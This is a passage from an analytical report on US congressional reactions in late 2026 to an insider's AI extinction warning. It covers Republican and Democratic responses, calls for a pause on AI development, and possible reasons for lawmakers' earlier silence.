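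This is a sensible rule for a busy legislator, who hears many forecasts of disaster and can check few of them. It works less well when several people with inside knowledge make the same prediction and one of them has given something up to make it. The lawmaker also supported a select committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to study the subject in depth. The lawmaker had therefore dismissed the warning without planning to study it, and a true warning could be ignored in the same way.

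### Whether Republican interest lasted

Reuters named Cruz, Moran, Luna and Hawley as Republicans who had called for action or pressed OpenAI by September 10. All four spoke before Trump's "hoax" post, although Trump was already dismissing the danger by September 11. Two weeks after Coxon's warning, Cruz was talking about rent-seeking. He may have been answering a different question, so this is weak evidence that Trump changed Cruz's tone.

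Hawley and Moran kept working on the issue. Hawley held his hearing on AI agents, and Moran helped launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus has seven Republicans, more than the four Republicans with safety concerns in the January count, but joining a caucus takes less conviction than speaking about extinction.

By late November, many Republicans were talking about a different AI issue. Nvidia had decided to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid questions about whether the company had complied with limits on chip exports to China. Trump had pushed the board to bring him back. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker records ten Republicans who questioned that decision or Nvidia's conduct. Two of them, Rick Crawford of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, were on the January list as concerned only about losing the AI race to China.

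These members were willing to disagree with Trump about chips, so fear of him can't fully explain why so few Republicans talk about catastrophic risk. Republicans can defend export controls and claim to be tougher on China than the president, but they risk being called soft on China if they ask to slow AI down. The tracker covers plans for investigations, though, so it would miss a Republican who only called for a safety law.

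### What Democrats promised after the election

In September, many Democrats described AI as a task for 2027. Morelle of New York said it should be one of the party's top priorities in the next Congress. Four days after Democrats won both chambers, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that they were already preparing new rules for the industry. By December 4, the party was arguing that AI's rapid growth required action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

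The leaders' most definite promises were to investigate. On November 23, Jeffries, by then the party's choice for speaker, promised a "wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and Schumer made a similar pledge. Congress could learn a lot about chip smuggling from such an investigation, but the investigation would not limit what AI companies may build.

The next day, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had spoken to the outlet. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

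*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators who responded to the warnings. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now". Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress must act. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the next year. His criticism applied to many in his own party as well as to the Republicans who still controlled Congress. Of the four, only Bernie Sanders called for a pause. The article quotes no Republican.

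The pause gained some support in the following days. Elissa Slotkin's call for a halt in December made her at least the third sitting member of Congress to ask for one, after Sanders and Casar. John Hickenlooper and Scott Wiener have asked for limits on self-improving AI rather than a full pause.

### What the response suggests about the earlier silence

Dozens of members of Congress spoke out two months before an election, when AI super PACs still had tens of millions of dollars. This is some evidence against the theory that money had kept them quiet. But nearly every state had already held its primaries, so most members would not face another one until 2028. Speaking at the same time as many colleagues also made each member a less likely target. In June, with many primaries still to come, a Brookings researcher told NOTUS that the AI industry's spending "obviously affects members of Congress".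 The episode is consistent with the view that money deters members from leading on an issue alone, but it doesn't prove it.

Some lawmakers stayed silent because they knew little about AI. The January count found nothing substantial about AI from more than a quarter of Congress. But inattention seems to have been the bigger problem, since the argument about extinction had been available to anyone who wanted it. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on it since mid-2025, though that total may include far more staff than members, and a briefing is easy to forget.

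Some members may still have feared ridicule. Most of those who called for action talked about risks, rules and urgency but did not repeat Coxon's word "extinction". Among Democrats, though, skeptics may have started to be the ones who feared embarrassment, since the committee leader who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously.

The theory that Congress had lacked a trusted messenger has the most direct support. According to IAPP, sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill. But Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", so the sources exaggerated or simplified. Earlier warnings from employees had drawn a weaker response, so an insider's word was not enough by itself.

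The hacks are the most important other cause of lawmakers' response. In August, when members knew about the hacks but had not heard from Coxon, a group of House Democrats wrote letters and asked for hearings. In September, after Coxon's warning, dozens of members spoke within three days. This suggests that the warning contributed to the response, though members had also had another month to learn about the hacks.

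The approaching election also gave Democrats a reason to speak, because they could blame Republicans for doing nothing. Morelle said that Republicans "should be ashamed". On September 9, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which made it less risky to support some kind of regulation. Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, used this to criticize Johnson, saying that everyone, "including the industry", wanted rules.

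Few members asked for a pause. Even those who were informed, alarmed and willing to speak mostly asked for testing, an off switch or a slower pace. Fear of super PACs or ridicule may have held some of them back, but many probably opposed a pause on its merits, because they worried about China or thought weaker rules would be enough.
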